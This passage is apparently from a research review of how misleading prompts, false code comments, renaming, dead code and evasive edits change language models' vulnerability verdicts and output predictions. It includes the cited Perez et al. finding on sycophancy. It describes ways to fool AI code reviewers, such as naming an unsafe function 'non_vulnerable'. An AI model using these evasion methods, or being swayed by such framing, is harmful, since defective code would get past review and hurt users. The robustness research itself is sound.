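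The other vendors' models don't fit this stepwise pattern well. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model from the cheaper end of Google's range, but it lost less recall and its threshold moved less than Sonnet 4.5's. DeepSeek V3, the only one of the six models whose size is public, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Its threshold moved almost twice as far as Gemini's.

Discrimination predicts the shifts better than age or likely size. Ranking the models by neutral d′ gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how little their thresholds moved, with Opus at one end and GPT-4o-mini and Haiku at the other. An ideal judge would also rely more on outside information when it could learn less from the code. On this account, Opus's threshold moved less because Opus was better at detecting vulnerabilities, not because it had learned to discount the prompt. This explanation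 requires scale only to improve detection, but six models with such imprecise d′ values can't establish whether it is correct.

Earlier work on agreement with users found the opposite relationship with size. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, reported that larger models more often repeated back the answer a user seemed to prefer, a tendency called sycophancy. Alexopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of cognitive biases in language models' decisions as evidence that larger models are more susceptible to framing. Their own results neither show nor refute that pattern. Perez and colleagues relied heavily on matters of opinion, such as politics and philosophy, where a model has no file to inspect. A more capable model may be better both at guessing what a user wants to hear and at finding the missing check in a file,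 and which ability affects its answer more could easily depend on the task.

### Alerts that were right for another reason

Calling Opus's alerts on patched files "false positives" is partly unfair, because a 700-line file can have flaws other than the catalogued one that was patched. Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 alerts on patched files under the neutral prompt, 40 from each model, and judged 181 to be false. The other 59, about a quarter, pointed to real bugs that were unrelated to the original CVE and that the projects' developers later fixed. One was a stack overflow in the image library OpenJPEG, caused by reading input without a length limit.

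Opus accounts for a large share of these. Of its 40 alerts, 23 (57.5%) were genuine, compared with 36 of the 200 (18%) from the other five models. If Opus's sample is representative, it flagged 88% of patched files but raised a purely false alarm on only about 37%. The estimate is rough because it is based on 40 alerts, and Alexopoulos and colleagues note that Opus may have seen the later fixes in training.

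This means Opus is better at finding bugs than its d′ of 0.54 suggests, because d′ counts the discovery of any other bug as an error. It also allows a more favourable reading of Opus's steadiness under the denial, some of which may come from having other real bugs to report. The prompt denied only one type of flaw, so a model that had found a different one could keep its "vulnerable" verdict without contradicting the prompt. Telling this apart from a tendency to flag code regardless of the prompt requires the model's explanations as well as its verdicts.

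### Why asserting a bug changed so little

The opposite framing, a prompt firmly asserting that a specific vulnerability was present, changed recall by less than 2.5 points for every model except Haiku. The main reason is that these five models already flagged at least 95% of the vulnerable files, so recall had little room to rise. Shahriar and colleagues give the same explanation for why asking for violations added few detections of easily recognized flaws.

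The ceiling may not be the whole explanation. Measured in c, the assertion made GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Gemini and Opus more inclined to flag code by 0.2 to 0.3, and Sonnet less inclined by about the same amount. The denial caused larger shifts in all five models. However, near 100%, these figures depend on very few files; GPT-4o-mini's increase from 97.2% to 98.4% came from three files.

Haiku is a better test because it had 32 points of room to rise. The assertion raised its recall by 15 points and its false positive rate by 14, a shift of 0.46 in c. The denial shifted c by 1.98 in the opposite direction. Unexpectedly, the share of vulnerable files Haiku flagged fell by 25 points after the weak hint that bugs may exist, so the hint didn't act as a simple instruction to be suspicious.

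Liu and Gao found a similar imbalance with claims about particular operations in a function. False alarms on patched functions did not significantly lower accuracy in any of their eleven model configurations, compared with true notes about the same operations. DeepSeek's standard model could have fallen well below the 67% of patched functions it cleared with true notes, but it cleared 79% with false alarms. From reading the answers, Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm leads the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas a reassurance leads it to move on. This explanation fits a claim that names a line of code, but it is less clear whether it applies to a general statement that a 700-line file is safe.

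### Neutral rewording

Paraphrases test whether newer models are steadier even when nobody is pushing them towards an answer.

*TREAT* compared 26 models on vulnerability detection using three versions of one prompt: the original from the PrimeVul benchmark and two paraphrases that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The wording changed the models' ranking considerably. GPT-4.1 did much better with the original than with either paraphrase, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked ten places lower with the original than with the first paraphrase. Elsewhere the paper describes Haiku's rank as varying between 3 and 18. On tasks such as translating code or predicting a program's output, most models kept the same rank, and none moved by more than five places.

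Prompt sensitivity was not confined to small models, since GPT-4.1 was OpenAI's flagship standard model when it came out. The evidence on size is otherwise thin, because the paper does not break the variation down by model size or by whether the model reasons, and two named examples are too few to establish a trend.

Ranks also make the changes look larger than they are. On single functions, the third-place model averaged 62.3% accuracy and the eighteenth-place model 53.5%, a gap of less than 9 points. Each prompt covered 200 such functions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.8. A model could therefore move several places with no change in wording. The stable ranks on the other tasks suggest that vulnerability verdicts are more sensitive to wording, but they could also mean that the models' accuracies were further apart on those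 tasks.

A newer experiment has the same difficulty separating the effect of wording from noise. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* used five prompts on four plugins, and the more specific prompts found more vulnerabilities than the general ones. The specific prompts also told the models more about what to look for, so they were not pure paraphrases of the general ones. With one exception, the leading models found a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, under every prompt. Strong models can be insensitive to wording when the flaw is easy for them. But MiniMax M2.5 had detection rates of 50%, 35% and 60% in three runs of the same set of prompts. Each run had only 20 combinations of prompt and plugin, so a single verdict changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

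### Size within one family

Published comparisons of different-sized models in the same family mostly measure vulnerability detection, not framing sensitivity. They are still useful because they show how size affects a model's baseline detection before the framing changes.

*TREAT* includes some. The figures below are averages over its three prompts on single functions. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

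| | Parameters | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 33% | 23% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 89% | 77% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 73% | 50% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 31% | 21% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 46% | 39% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 60% | 49% | 55.5% |

Increasing Llama 3.1 from 8 to 70 billion parameters nearly tripled its recall but more than tripled its false positive rate. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points, which is within the noise. The Qwen3 models show the same pattern with smaller changes. In both families, the larger models mainly flagged code more often. Llama 3.3, a later release with 70 billion parameters, flagged less code than the Llama 3.1 model of the same size and got more verdicts right. This gain in accuracy was, if anything, larger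 than the gain from size.

This complicates comparisons of framing effects across model sizes. If a reassuring sentence raised the threshold of both Llama 3.1 models by one standard deviation, the smaller model's recall would fall from 33% to about 8% and the larger one's from 89% to about 59%, losses of 25 and 30 points. An alarming sentence of equal strength would add about 38 points to the smaller model's recall and at most 11 to the larger one's. The larger model would appear much less sensitive to alarm and slightly more sensitive to reassurance, even though both thresholds had moved by the same amount.

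Whether larger models detect vulnerabilities better seems to depend on the period and the task. *To Err is Machine* (2024) compared models from families including Llama 2, Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 to 34 billion parameters across these three) and found no correlation between size and performance (R² = 0.02, p = 0.72). Larger models did follow the prompt better, which reduced one kind of sensitivity to surrounding text. Code Llama 7B often analysed the worked examples in the prompt instead of the function it was asked about, the 13B version did so less, and the 34B version never did.

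*VulnGym* (2026) reports clearer gains from scale on a harder task, in which an agent searches a whole repository for vulnerabilities. Among four sizes of Qwen3.5, the 27-billion-parameter model was best at every level of difficulty and the only one to find anything in the hardest cases. Even here, larger models did not always do better, as the 4-billion model beat the 9-billion one on the easy cases.

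The available size comparisons are less encouraging for sensitivity to wording. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) changed one or three characters in requests to write code and tested whether the resulting programs were less secure. The edits tended to affect gpt-oss, with 120 billion parameters, more than Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion. Part of the reason is that the smaller model's code was already worse, which left less room for the edits to degrade it. The two models also come from different companies, and the paper tested how they write code rather than how they judge it.

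### Models released after Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5's steadiness could have been the start of a general improvement. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most vulnerable code changes under all 15 descriptions tested, while five weaker models often approved them. However, the benchmark has no safe changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would score perfectly.

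Liu and Gao ran a better-controlled test on seven further models from four vendors, all with reasoning switched off, and the results are less reassuring. Compared with true notes, false reassuring ones cut recall by 19 points for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Both of these recent models lost more recall to a specific false claim than Opus 4.5 lost to a blunt denial. The two experiments differ too much to rank the models, but the results show that models released in 2026 can still be misled.

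Their set also includes the closest available comparison of model sizes under misleading context, across three tiers of Alibaba's Qwen3.7. Recall fell by 14 points for Flash, the cheapest tier, and by 13 for Max, the most capable. The drop for Plus, the middle tier, was not significant. Tiers are only a stand-in for size, and each comparison rests on 83 functions, but there is no sign of steady improvement from the lowest tier to the highest. Two DeepSeek models that both reasoned before answering also showed no advantage for the larger model. The smaller one's recall was roughly unchanged, at 87% with true notes and 90% with falsely reassuring ones, while the larger one's fell from 97% to 83%. The larger model was tested on just 29 functions, and its drop was not statistically significant.

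Kimi K3 lost 19 points of recall, whereas neither kind of false note affected its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. The newer model may not be easier to mislead, however, because K2.6 flagged most code whatever the notes said. K2.6 cleared only 22% of the patched functions when it had true notes, and it gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers. K3 may instead have stopped flagging most code.

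## Vulnerability judgments when the code is altered but the flaw is not

Renaming variables or adding dead code leaves a flaw in place, so a changed verdict suggests that the model relied on names, layout or familiar patterns.

### Trivial edits and the models of 2023

Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, ran an early test that later studies still borrow from. They used their framework, SecLLMHolmes, to test eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Code Llama. For the simplest edits, they took 12 short handwritten programs in C and Python, half of them vulnerable and half patched. They made seven edited copies of each, with randomly renamed parameters, a randomly renamed function, unreachable code, code inside comments, extra spaces, extra line breaks or an unused function. They then counted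 how many correct answers became wrong.

In the first version of the paper, *Can Large Language Models Identify And Reason About Security Vulnerabilities?*, none of GPT-4's answers on the 84 edited programs changed from right to wrong under the plainest prompt. Twelve did when the prompt told GPT-4 to work through the code in steps, as a security expert would. None did with a different step-by-step prompt that included worked examples. Asking for reasoning therefore had no consistent effect on stability. Some of those 12 changes may be due to chance, because GPT-4 sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

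Code Llama 34B also lost no right answers under the plainest prompt, but this is less impressive because it flagged patched code too. When Ullah and colleagues ran that prompt ten times on each program in two vulnerable and patched pairs, the model flagged all four programs every time. A detector that flags everything never changes its answer, so an edit that keeps the flaw can't make a right answer wrong. The count of lost right answers also leaves out wrong answers that an edit turned right.

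A second set of edits added misleading clues to the code. When the unsafe function was renamed `non_vulnerable`, Code Llama 34B went from right to wrong on 9 of 12 programs under the plainest prompt, GPT-3.5 on one and GPT-4 on none. This edit is a framing placed in the code instead of the prompt. GPT-4 was easier to mislead with a sanitizing function (one meant to make input safe) called in a way that left the flaw in place. Under the prompt with worked examples, this edit turned its answers from right to wrong on 5 of 9 programs. Ullah and colleagues report that changed names or added library functions could produce wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4.

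### One renaming and one piece of dead code

This invented C function has a use-after-free flaw (CWE-416), meaning that it reads memory it has already given back:

```c
int last_score(void)
{
    int *scores = malloc(4 * sizeof(int));
    if (scores == NULL)
        return -1;
    scores[3] = 7;
    free(scores);
    return scores[3];
}
```

The call to `free` releases the memory, and the last line reads from it anyway. Renaming changes every name the programmer chose and nothing else:

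```c
int fn_b(void)
{
    int *blk = malloc(4 * sizeof(int));
    if (blk == NULL)
        return -1;
    blk[3] = 7;
    free(blk);
    return blk[3];
}
```

Dead code is code that never runs. Here it is a loop placed between the release and the read:

```c
    free(scores);
    for (int i = 0; i < 1 / 2; i++)
        scores = malloc(4 * sizeof(int));
    return scores[3];
```

In C, dividing the integer 1 by 2 gives 0, so the loop never runs and the flaw remains. Someone skimming the code would see a new allocation after the memory is freed and might conclude that the last line is safe. This is a harder test than renaming because the code contains a false reason to judge the function safe.

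### Ten models on edited programs

The edits Lu and colleagues made to their 100 Juliet programs were heavier than those in SecLLMHolmes. The set has 20 programs for each of five classes of weakness: command injection, integer overflow, resource exhaustion, use after free and null pointer dereference. In the one example they print in full, the edited program has new names, three extra arithmetic functions, a loop that never runs, and one original loop split into three. The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent, since the original fills an array with 5s and the edited version, as printed, fills it with 11s, but both have the same use-after-free flaw.

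Their main score is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). A hit on vulnerable code requires the model to state the right cause, and GPT-5 judged whether it had. Two of the researchers checked 400 of GPT-5's judgments and found errors in 9% of those that rejected a model's reasoning and 1.5% of those that accepted it.

These are the scores under the basic prompt, which asks only whether the code is vulnerable and why:

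| | Type | Original | Edited | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Standard | 20.4 | 14.4 | 6.0 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Standard | 28.3 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 41.3 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 50.5 | 11.9 | 38.6 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 51.8 | 12.0 | 39.8 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Standard | 40.0 | 24.1 | 15.9 | 60% |
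| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 89.1 | 72.1 | 17.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 75.0 | 57.8 | 17.2 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 69.1 | 22.9 | 46.2 | 33% |
| Grok 4 | Reasoning | 69.2 | 23.6 | 45.5 | 34% |

Whether reasoning models look steadier than standard models depends on whether the drop is measured in points or as a share of the original score. Reasoning models lost 31 points on average and standard models lost 24, which makes reasoning look harmful. But the reasoning models kept 58% of their average score, which fell from 76 to 44, while the standard models kept 39% of theirs, which fell from 39 to 15.

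Both measures can mislead. Qwen2.5 7B lost the fewest points of the ten models, but mainly because it started with only 20. It also kept the third-largest share of its score, although it found the right cause in only about one in seven of the edited vulnerable programs.

The group averages also hide large differences among the reasoning models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept about four fifths of their scores, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 kept about a third, no better than a 3-billion-parameter Llama. Neither a trained reasoning phase nor large size was enough to keep diagnoses stable. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, kept the smallest share of all, and QwQ-32B did slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, which is about 20 times larger.

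### What changed when the scores fell

The published precision and recall imply that the scores are based on about 50 vulnerable and 50 safe programs before editing and slightly more of each afterwards, so the two sets don't match exactly.

| | Right cause found, original | Right cause found, edited | False alarms, original | False alarms, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29 | 6 | 33 | 42 |
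| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 31 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 12 | 22 | 41 |
| Grok 4 | 37 | 13 | 20 | 45 |

DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and Grok raised more false alarms on the edited code and found far fewer of the real causes. They probably still flagged most of the vulnerable programs, but for the wrong reason, so DeepSeek-V3's 40-point loss can't be read as the share of its verdicts that changed. Some verdicts did change. In the printed example, DeepSeek-V3 judged the edited program safe on the grounds that it allocated and released its memory properly.

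The edits themselves may have caused some of the false alarms. One added function returns `a + (b - c)`, which can overflow for large inputs, although the program only calls it with small constants. Llama 3.1 8B made a similar mistake about the edited program, warning that another added function might return a huge or negative array size.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the closest to a matched pair in this experiment. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further to reason at length, so the two share an architecture, a size and most of their training data. Comparing them avoids the differences in vendor and scale that confound most other comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

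R1 found the right cause in 24 of about 50 edited vulnerable programs, and V3 in 6 of about 50, a difference far too large to be chance. R1's higher starting point doesn't explain the gap, because R1's recall also fell less on the z scale from signal detection, by 0.7 standard deviations compared with 1.4 for V3.

But this comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because R1's extra training changed its weights and may have made it better at following code even when it writes few steps. Lu and colleagues also list the models only as deepseek-v3 and deepseek-r1, although DeepSeek released more than one version of each. R1 may also have had a small advantage from how the test was built. According to one version of the paper, GPT-5, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 checked the edited programs by majority vote, so an edit that confused R1 would have been less likely to get into the test.

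The comparison is good evidence that DeepSeek's reasoning training, taken as a whole, made diagnoses of these small programs more stable. It can't separate the effect of writing out long reasoning from the training's other effects. The Gemini and Grok results suggest that the finding may not extend to other vendors' reasoning models.

### Naming the weakness class

Lu and colleagues also tried a prompt that names a class of weakness and asks whether the code has it. With this prompt, the average loss from the edits fell from 26.7 points to 14.5.

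| | Original, class named | Edited, class named | Points lost | Points lost under the basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.9 | 44.2 | 24.7 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 71.1 | 15.6 | 17.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.7 | 65.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0 | 80.0 | 16.0 | 46.2 |
| Grok 4 | 92.8 | 72.6 | 20.2 | 45.5 |

So a cue in the prompt can make judgments more stable as well as bias them. Naming the vulnerability class narrows the question but leaves the verdict open, unlike telling the model that no flaw exists. Lu and colleagues suggest that naming the class keeps the model's attention on the relevant features.

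Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because a prompt that mentions use after free already states much of the cause. But the prompt also cut false alarms on safe code, where naming the cause earns no credit. On the edited programs, Gemini's false alarms fell from 41 to 5 and Grok's from 45 to 13. A search limited to use-after-free flaws would exclude a possible overflow in an added function.

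Two models don't fit the pattern. QwQ-32B lost more points when the class was named than when it wasn't. Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher on the edited programs than on the originals (57.8 against 51.5), but its false alarms rose from 25 to 49, which is nearly every safe program in the set. That looks like a lower threshold for flagging, which can raise F1.

Under this prompt, DeepSeek-V3's recall fell by about 1.1 standard deviations and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.5, about the same ratio as before. The reasoning model's advantage therefore doesn't seem to come only from guessing better which kind of flaw to look for.

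### Label hints and memory

Juliet's programs come with comments such as "FLAW" that mark the vulnerable line. If the models saw these comments in the original programs, part of the measured loss would come from removing them. Lu and colleagues describe removing the hints as a step in making the edited set, so it is unclear whether the "original" scores were measured before or after that step.

The evidence suggests that hints were not the main cause. The original program printed in the paper has no comments and a neutral function name, `func1`. Gemini and Grok also each raised about 20 false alarms on the 50 safe originals, which would be surprising if comments were giving away the label. Some leakage is still possible, and it would make every model look less stable than it is.

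The models may also have been trained on Juliet, since the suite is public and much older than any of them. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) found a similar problem in bug fixing. Renaming significantly reduced the number of bugs that Claude 3.7 could fix, probably because the original names had cued memorized solutions. Losses were larger on Defects4J, a well-known collection of Java bugs, than on the other benchmark tested, and for three open models they grew with the model's familiarity with the code. A model that had memorized the original Juliet programs could lose many points when the code is altered without being any worse at analysing unfamiliar code. Lu and colleagues also note that these synthetic programs lack the links between functions that make real vulnerabilities hard to trace.

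### Steadier is not the same as more accurate

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training instead of comparing finished products. They fine-tuned five open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, training them further on labelled examples. They trained each model in two ways, once to give only a verdict and once to write an explanation first. GPT-5.4 wrote the example explanations after seeing the correct label, the weakness class and the developers' description of the fix.

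Huang and colleagues then applied the seven trivial edits from SecLLMHolmes to the test functions. The models trained only on verdicts lost 3.9 to 7.2 F1 points. The models trained with explanations mostly lost about 1.1 points or less, and a few scores rose slightly. Because each comparison starts from the same model, this is cleaner evidence on the effect of reasoning than a comparison of commercial products. However, these were small models trained to imitate written explanations, not to reason at length.

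The steadier models were also worse at detecting vulnerabilities. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on unedited code. One test compared vulnerable functions with their patched versions, and the other compared them with unrelated safe functions. The d′ values, which measure how well the model distinguishes vulnerable functions from safe ones, are calculated from the published rates.

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | d′ |
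|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched functions, verdict only | 72.4% | 62.5% | 66.1% | 0.28 |
| Patched functions, with explanation | 49.3% | 43.0% | 54.3% | 0.16 |
| Unrelated functions, verdict only | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% | 1.76 |
| Unrelated functions, with explanation | 61.2% | 26.7% | 67.4% | 0.91 |

On patched functions, training with explanations mostly made the model less willing to flag code. Huang and colleagues think a model trained this way calls a function safe when it can't construct a complete argument for a flaw. An F1 of 54% is also close to the score from random guessing. About 57% of the functions in this test were vulnerable, so a detector that flagged half of them at random would score about 53%. One that flagged everything would score about 73%, higher than both versions of Qwen3-8B, and its verdicts would stay the same however the code was edited.

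A claim that a model is steadier needs a separate claim about accuracy, because stability only requires the verdict on the edited code to match the verdict on the original, and both can be wrong. If a model is already close to guessing, an edit can't reduce its accuracy much. Huang and colleagues raise a similar concern about another of their results, where low recall may have hidden an effect of how much a patch changed the code.

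The results on unrelated functions are better evidence of real stability, because the explaining model performed well above chance on them and still lost little. However, explanations cut Qwen3-8B's d′ by about half, from 1.76 to 0.91. Even if the verdict-only version had lost 7.2 points, the largest loss in the study, its F1 on edited code would still have been about 76%, well above the explaining version's 67%. The verdict-only version is therefore probably the better choice for that task, even though it is less stable.

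A 1-point loss in F1 doesn't show that almost every verdict stayed the same, because flips in opposite directions can offset each other in F1, as they can in a recall gap.

### Newer models and heavier rewriting

Broader tests show mixed results for both reasoning and scale. In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 7 to 671 billion parameters on code rewritten with 19 obfuscation techniques. Obfuscation makes a program hard to read without changing what it does, and some of these techniques went much further than renaming, for example by mixing in a second programming language. The reasoning models did better on the plain code but were more sensitive to the rewriting. That may be a real weakness, or it may partly reflect that better detectors have more correct answers to lose, as in the column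 of points lost for Lu and colleagues' models.

The same study found that models with fewer than 8 billion parameters were unstable and larger ones were more stable, but further increases in size brought diminishing gains. Some rewrites improved detection, apparently by removing surface features that had misled the models. Counting changed verdicts alone would therefore misclassify these improvements as failures.

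Other work finds that models newer than those of 2023 still have this problem. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested six such models and concluded that detection was still brittle under edits that preserve meaning. Most of the 18 models that Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* also lost performance, although most coped fairly well when abstract labels replaced the code's original wording. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that edits chosen to mislead the detector could reverse 44% of GPT-5-mini's correct detections, 87% of GPT-4o's and 99% of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's. GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, but it is also newer than the other two, so its advantage could come from either.

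No published experiment seems to compare how often the same model's verdicts flip on edited code with reasoning on and off. *SWE-Test* (2026) tested part of this by varying the reasoning effort of one model, GLM-5.1, while it searched for vulnerabilities. With feedback from its attempts, the model succeeded in 25% of 60 trials at low effort, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 7%, 3% and 18%. More reasoning helped GLM-5.1 find vulnerabilities, at least at the highest setting, but the experiment did not test whether the model's judgments stay the same when the code is edited.

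## Altered code in tasks that ask what a program does

Researchers have tested stability more directly on output prediction, a simpler task than finding vulnerabilities. The model gets a short program and an input and must state what the program returns. Running the program gives the right answer, so nobody has to judge an explanation or trust a label.

### A program with two false comments

This invented Python function adds up the prices above 10:

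```python
def f(prices):
    total = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 10:       # this branch never runs
            total += p
    return total         # for [5, 20, 30] this gives 55
```

The question is what `f([5, 20, 30])` returns. The answer is 50, because the loop skips 5 and adds 20 and 30. Python ignores comments, and tracing the loop's three passes is enough to show that both comments are false. A model that relied on the first would answer 0, and one that relied on the second would answer 55, the sum of all three prices. The second comment is harder to dismiss because it gives a specific, believable result.

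### Model size and written steps

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 standard models and three reasoning models on 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 use short functions written by a language model, and 479 use solutions people submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice site. Lam and colleagues altered the programs in four ways. One version combined new names, convoluted conditions and junk code. The other three added plainly false comments, false messages in print statements, or a plausible but wrong hint about the result.

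The standard models lost an average of 23.2% of their original score when they answered directly and 13.8% when prompted to work through the code in steps. Because the weights are the same in both conditions, the smaller loss is good evidence that writing out steps makes answers more stable.

The test also includes several sizes of Llama and Qwen models. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, whose overall averages are almost the same as those in the final version. The points lost are calculated from the other two columns.

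| | Original accuracy | Share of score lost | Points lost | Share lost with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 23.0% | 8.1 | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 20.4% | 10.6 | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 15.8% | 9.3 | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | 37.9% | 16.1 | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | 30.4% | 14.7 | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | 23.6% | 14.1 | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 23.3% | 13.6 | 10.6% |

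Larger models kept a larger share of their score in both families, which Lam and colleagues take as a clear benefit of scale. The benefit looks smaller in percentage points, since Llama's losses show no trend with size and Qwen's fall only from 16 points to 14. When the models wrote out their steps, the largest model in each family was still the most stable, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost more than the 7-billion one.

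Model generation also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B lost 16.4% of its score, while the older Llama 3.1 70B lost 20.4%.

Written steps helped most against false hints, where the average loss in accuracy fell from 19.7% to 6.2%. They helped least against false print statements (23.6% to 19.6%), because models often included the printed messages in their trace of the program. Telling models to ignore comments worked only when they also wrote out steps. On the LeetCode questions, false comments cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 68% to 40% when it answered directly, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. With written steps, the comments cut accuracy from 92% to 70%, and the instruction raised it to 82%.

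### Reasoning models in TREAT

*TREAT*, published in October 2025, applied the *CodeCrash* alterations to newer models. It tested them on output prediction, although its paraphrase test had covered vulnerability detection. The reasoning models ran with reasoning on, and the standard models answered directly. The table shows selected results as changes relative to each model's original score.

| | Original score | Average change | False hints | False comments | False print statements | Altered structure |
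|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning on** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 99.5 | 0.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | −1.0% | −1.9% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1 | −2.8% | −5.9% | −2.5% | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.6 | −4.0% | −3.4% | −4.9% | −3.4% | −4.4% |
| o4-mini | 99.0 | −5.6% | −6.8% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7 | −6.5% | −7.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −8.6% |
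| Qwen3-235B | 97.6 | −12.3% | −8.4% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −2.5% |
| **Direct answers** | | | | | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.6 | −6.7% | −3.9% | −7.9% | −7.3% | −7.9% |
| GPT-4o | 73.1 | −20.7% | −21.1% | −21.1% | −28.3% | −12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6 | −28.3% | −33.8% | −31.1% | −27.2% | −21.2% |

On average, scores fell 4.6% for the seven reasoning models and 21.5% for the nine standard models. The published scores are consistent with a set of 208 questions, so half a percent is about one question. GPT-5's average change was zero because it answered one more question correctly under one alteration and one fewer under another.

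The comparison overstates what the trained reasoning phase adds, because the standard models could not write out steps. GPT-4o lost 20.7% in this comparison, but in *CodeCrash* its loss fell from about 18% to 4% when it wrote out steps. That 4% loss is within the range of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 still lost about 12% with steps, so DeepSeek-R1's training may have added something beyond writing out steps.

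Two of the reasoning models, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, resisted renaming and junk code but were easily misled by false comments. o4-mini lost 13.6% of its score to the comments, or about 28 questions, but only one question to altered structure. Qwen3-235B lost 27.6% to comments, compared with 4.9% for Qwen3-32B, and had three times the average loss. The two Qwen models are hard to rank by size, because Qwen3-235B has more parameters in total but uses fewer for each token.

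### Runaway reasoning on false hints

The three reasoning models in *CodeCrash* also coped well with altered structure, but they reacted to plausible false hints by reasoning for much longer. These are the results on the LeetCode questions in the paper's earlier version, with o3-mini at two settings for reasoning effort:

| | Average tokens, original | Average tokens, false hint | Points of accuracy lost |
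|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 240 | 330 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 1,084 | 3,767 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 906 | 2,597 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 1,518 | 3,713 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B used roughly two to three times as many tokens and still answered nearly all the questions correctly. A longer check seems reasonable when a comment contradicts the code. o3-mini also used more tokens, but its accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further at high effort (13 points on the 800 simpler questions) than at low effort (11 points). More reasoning therefore did not protect this model, although each condition ran only once and a 20,000-token limit may have cut off some high-effort answers.

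In four of the 479 LeetCode questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning ran past 32,000 tokens. In one case that Lam and colleagues describe in detail, the model worked out the correct answer, −1, and then came to a comment giving the result as 12. It tried to justify 12, repeated its trace, got −1 again and could not reconcile the two. It went from repeated checks to listing possibilities one by one, and then to inventing explanations. Words such as "wait" and "perhaps" accumulated at a quadratic rate, and the output ended with more than 12,000 tokens of "Hmm".

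Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". It affected less than 1% of the questions, so it barely changed QwQ-32B's accuracy. The ordinary doubling or tripling of tokens matters more in practice, because anyone who can add a comment to a program can make it more expensive to analyze.

### Newer models and code agents

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on the 800 simpler questions. They either changed the code's structure, for example by swapping blocks and adding dead code, or replaced the variable names with common but irrelevant ones.

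| | Original code | Altered structure | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% |

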